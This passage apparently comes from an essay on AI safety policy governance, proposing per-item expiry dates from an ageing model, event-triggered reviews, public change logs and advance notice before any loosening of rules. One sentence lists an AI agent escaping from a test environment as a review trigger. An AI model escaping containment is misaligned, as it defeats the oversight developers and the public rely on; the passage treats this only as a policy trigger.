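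Expiry dates force someone to look at old advice. The ageing model gives a rough way to set them. To replace a document while at least 80% of its items are still valid, and ignoring drafting time, its writers need

T = M × ln(1/0.8) / ln 2 ≈ 0.32 × M.

That is about 21 months for a median life of 5.5 years, and just under four months for a median of one year. Few organisations could rewrite a whole document every four months, so it makes sense to date each item separately. Expiry suits advice better than duties. Engineers know to check a list of recommended tools after it lapses, but if a committee misses a meeting and a duty to contain agents lapses, nobody has to contain them, so duties should stay in force until a replacement is ready.

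Waiting for a scheduled review can also be too slow. Like the writers of living guidelines, AI developers could agree in advance on events that trigger a review, such as an agent escaping from a test environment, models scoring near the maximum on a benchmark, or a new model beating its predecessor by a set margin. The review should start within days, even if it leaves the text unchanged.

Public change logs make it harder to weaken a policy unnoticed. A useful log shows the old and new wording, the date, the reason, and whether the change makes the rule stricter or looser. California gives companies 30 days to publish changes, so a company could work under looser rules for a month before anyone outside knew. It would be better to let companies tighten a policy immediately but require them to announce any loosening in advance, say by 90 days. That is longer than the gap between some recent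 models, so a company could rarely relax a rule just to release the model it had ready. An outside body could approve urgent exceptions, such as when a required safeguard turns out to be harmful.
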